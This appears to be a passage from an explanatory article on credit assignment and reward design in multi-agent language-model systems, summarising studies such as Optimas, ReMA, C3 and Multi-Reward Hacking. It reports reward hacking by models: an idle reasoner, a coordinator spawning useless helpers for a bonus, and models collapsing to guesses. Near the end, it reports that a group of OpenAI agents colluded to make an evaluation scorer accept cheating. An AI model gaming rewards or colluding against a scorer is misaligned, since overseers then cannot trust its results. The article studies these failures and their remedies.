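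The theorem also assumes that each step finds the best setting for its component and that only one setting is best. Neither assumption is likely to hold for prompts, because the experiments compared three candidate wordings at a time, and two different wordings can easily work equally well.

### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues built a system for each of five tasks and compared Optimas with several other tuning methods. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

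| Task | Before tuning | Best other tuning method | Optimas | Reported gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Predict a shopper's next item (Amazon) | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 | 14.3% |
| Answer medical questions (PubMedQA) | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 | 1.8% |
| Search biomedical records (STaRK-Prime) | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 | 22.1% |
| Answer questions from several passages (HotpotQA) | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 12.4% |
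| Write and check code (BigCodeBench) | 36.67 | 35.71 | 38.92 | 9.0% |

The paper reports an average gain of 11.92 per cent over the best baseline, but two of the five figures use a weaker comparison. The 14.3 per cent for Amazon is the gain over the untuned system, and the gain over the best other method is 10.7 per cent. For code, the best baseline is the untuned system, which beat the other tuning methods, and the gain over it is 6.1 per cent. Correcting both figures lowers the average to about 10.6 per cent.

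Some of the tests were also small. On the Amazon test, which had 99 shoppers, Optimas predicted about two more items correctly than the best other method. On the code test, which had 70 tasks, it solved fewer than two additional tasks compared with the untuned system. The gains in biomedical search and HotpotQA are more convincing. Optimas also used about as many full system runs as its main competitors, and it was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy, a tool that rewrites prompts, raised the HotpotQA score by 11 points but lowered the Amazon score by three.

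The researchers also tested how often a local reward gives the higher score to whichever of two outputs leads to the better final result. The learned rewards were right for 77.96 per cent of pairs on average. GPT-4o, a much larger model, judged the same kind of outputs after reading 20 examples and was right for 49.52 per cent, no better than guessing. It probably did badly because the value of an intermediate output depends on what the later components do with it, which is hard to tell from the output alone.

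The accuracy of the learned rewards ranged from 65 per cent on medical questions to 91 per cent on code. Overall, they were wrong on more than a fifth of pairs, so the alignment condition holds only roughly in practice. In tests on two components, more accurate local rewards led to higher final scores.

### Why one component learned to be brief

Wu and colleagues found that one learned local reward in the HotpotQA system gave higher scores to short outputs, and that the tuned prompt included an instruction to limit output length. They attribute this to the final measure, F1, and present it as evidence that people can interpret the learned rewards.

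F1 compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose the question is who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the reference answer is "Marie Curie":

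| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marie Curie | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Pierre Curie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Marie Curie won that prize for discovering radium and polonium | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The wrong name scores higher than the correct sentence because half of its words match the reference answer. A component that learns to give shorter answers therefore raises F1 even if its answers become no more accurate.

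The local reward worked as designed. It learned which outputs lead to a higher final score, which partly rewards brevity. A better-aligned local reward would have reproduced this bias toward brevity more faithfully. The validation check could not catch the problem because it also uses F1. The parcel company had the same problem when it gave its depots aligned rewards and they learned to turn the farms away.

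People may want short answers from a quiz program, so the preference for them did no obvious harm here. It would matter more if someone used the same system to explain medical results to patients. The designers could then score answers by whether a reader can find the correct fact in them, but they would have to collect new pairs and retrain the local rewards.

### A team in which one agent stops working

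Designers can also train the language models themselves by reinforcement learning, and the simplest choice is a team reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, a method in which one model plays two roles. A planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps, and a reasoner does the calculations. They take turns until the reasoner gives an answer, and every turn receives the same reward, based on whether the answer is correct.

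ReMA uses a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The team attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average across those attempts. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's access to it and recording how much the predictions for the next turn changed. Both roles had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The reasoner often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written.

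The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. Its average over seven mathematics tests rose from 50.2 to 52.0 per cent. But a single model trained without a partner averaged 55.1 per cent, so the second role made the result worse.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reasoner's idleness to the training formula, which divides the learning signal for each attempt by its number of turns. Each turn of a correct two-turn conversation gets half of the signal, while each turn of a correct six-turn conversation gets a sixth. Conversations with an idle reasoner tend to be shorter, so the formula reinforces them more strongly. Researchers blamed similar laziness in StarCraft agents on each agent's limited view, but that explanation does not fit here because the reasoner can read the whole conversation.

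This is probably only part of the cause. The paper argues that short conversations also have an advantage when the answer is wrong, but its formula implies the reverse, since it discourages each turn of a wrong two-turn conversation three times as strongly. If short and long conversations were correct equally often, the two effects would roughly cancel.

The researchers removed the division, added a reward for turns that influence the next one, and let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. With these changes, the team averaged 58.4 per cent on the seven tests, 3.4 points more than the single model. It scored 52.3 per cent on a set of olympiad problems. That score fell to 47.9 per cent when they put the division back and to 45.3 per cent when they left out the influence reward, so both changes seem to have helped.

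Influence is a proxy for contribution. A confident but wrong suggestion can change the next turn as much as a good one, so the method still needs the reward for correct answers to distinguish between them.

### Replaying the conversation

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure contributions more directly. StarCraft researchers could not return to an arbitrary moment of a battle, so COMA had to predict what another action would have led to. A team that communicates only in writing leaves a full record, so researchers can return to any message, replace it and let the team finish again.

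Their method, C3, samples several alternative messages from the agent at the same point in the conversation. It runs the rest of the team from each one and averages the rewards. If each alternative gets the same number of runs, its credit is:

credit of message j = average reward after j − average reward after the other alternatives

Suppose a planner writes two plans, and the team solves the problem in three of four runs with plan A and one of four with plan B. Plan A gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and plan B gets −0.5.

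C3 replaces a message with another that the same agent might have written. A difference reward would often remove the message instead, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does to reduce computation. But later agents then have to work from an input with a gap, which they may never meet in normal use. Chen and colleagues show that more runs do not remove the resulting bias. This bias shifts the credit of all the alternatives at one point equally, so the agent still learns which message is best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

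In the main experiment, one agent planned a solution and another carried it out. Both started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers trained each method five times and gave it eight runs per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Source of the learning signal | MATH500 | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value network (MAPPO) | 69.3 | 92.9 |
| Shared score for the whole conversation | 74.5 | 93.4 |
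| C3 | 82.8 | 93.4 |

The gain of about eight points on MATH500 is much larger than the variation between training runs, but C3 had no advantage over the shared score on the easier school problems. These results come from a setting that tightly limited message length. When the researchers quadrupled the limit and used a different set of tests, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO. They trained only one model with each method in this comparison.

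They also checked how accurately C3 assigns credit. They ran each alternative another 16 times, ranked the alternatives by the results, and compared that ranking with C3's, which came from four runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A network trained to predict the rewards from the same data reached only 0.29.

Replay works less well in long chains. The researchers split the runs for a team's opening message in half and tested whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the opening message affected the result so little that random variation almost completely hid the effect. In the terms of the bar problem, the message's credit is aligned, because it is still correct on average, but has low learnability,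 because an agent could learn very little from it.

The replay is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including search results and the contents of any memory. A team that has emailed a customer cannot unsend the email and try a different one. Most systems of systems also act on the world in ways they cannot undo, so they would need a simulator, as air traffic did.

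Other recent studies also favour individual credit, though less clearly. *COSAC* (2026) tested four small language models that answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, the final team reward was 0.910 with individual credit and 0.838 with a shared score. With only ten questions, this gap could easily be due to chance. Under another reward setting, the shared score did slightly better.

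*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that difference rewards gave better results than an approximation of Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over all the teams it could join. According to the paper, this was because the Shapley method tended to reward agents for reviewing one another's work and reaching agreement, which had little effect on the decisive steps.

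### Adding rewards together

Designers often want a team to be fast or cheap as well as correct, so they add terms to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes how a coordinator that earns a bonus for running helpers in parallel can start helpers that do no useful work to collect the bonus.

The makers of the Kimi models added a third reward term for helpers that finish their tasks, and they reduced the weights of both extra terms to zero as training went on. This matters because a coordinator could also satisfy the third term by handing out trivial tasks. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring the speed-up from parallel work without rewarding it.

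*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such sums go wrong even when each term measures something useful. The paper studies single models, but its argument applies to any learner whose reward is a sum.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a short one. It can either guess briefly or work the problem out. Let η be the chance that either approach gives an answer that is both correct and short. Otherwise, a guess is short but wrong, while working the problem out gives a long answer that is correct with probability ρ. The expected rewards are:

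- Guess: 1 + η
- Work it out: 2η + (1 − η)ρ

Guessing earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more reward than working, which is positive unless one of the probabilities is 1. Guessing has the advantage because the agent can be certain of being brief but not of being correct. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing earns 1.10 and working earns 1.01, although the guesses are correct 10 per cent of the time and the worked answers 91 per cent.

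The remedy is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ)

Here "correct" and "short" are each 1 or 0, and λ sets how much brevity matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. Guessing then earns 0.10 on average, and working out the answer earns about 0.51.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four different extra rewards. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

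| Extra reward | Correctness only | Sum of both rewards | Extra reward only if correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short answer | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Negative number as the answer | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
| Fast program | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| Program that stops almost at once | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

The rewards for negative numbers and for programs that stop almost at once are deliberately flawed, since few or no correct solutions have those properties. A designer might reasonably reward brevity and speed, however. When the reward was the sum of correctness and brevity, the model's answers shrank to about nine tokens (words or fragments of words), only enough for a guess. With the conditional reward, answers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 when only correctness was rewarded, and the model kept most of its accuracy.

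A smaller weight on the extra reward did not reliably help. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the model still collapsed to guesses. One reason is that standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and one is short. The short attempt gets 0.1 and the others get 0, which puts the short attempt 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.01 would put it equally far above.

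The conditional reward requires the designers to know which term matters most. To choose that term, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least. They expect a reward with an easy shortcut to change the model a lot. This method selected correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a reward that changes the model little may still be a poor match for the goal.

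### When a language model is the judge

The conditional reward also relies on a reliable test of correctness. Mathematics problems have reference answers and programs have tests, but many other tasks have neither, so designers use language models as judges. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes one method in which a language model scores every action of every agent. In another, called QLLM, a language model writes the program that divides credit among the agents.

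A judge of this kind can be wrong about both the goal and each agent's contribution to it. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on a judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots and can learn to exploit them. The survey of orchestration traces adds that a judge from the same family as the models it scores may drift along with them until its scores carry no information.

Agents may also target the scoring process. In August 2026, investigators found that a group of OpenAI's agents had worked together for days to make an evaluation's scorer accept cheating, according to Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

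Training a judge against something other than another model's opinion can make it more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives the example of CriticLean, a judge of mathematical work that learns from Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean 4 can confirm that a proof follows from its premises, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.
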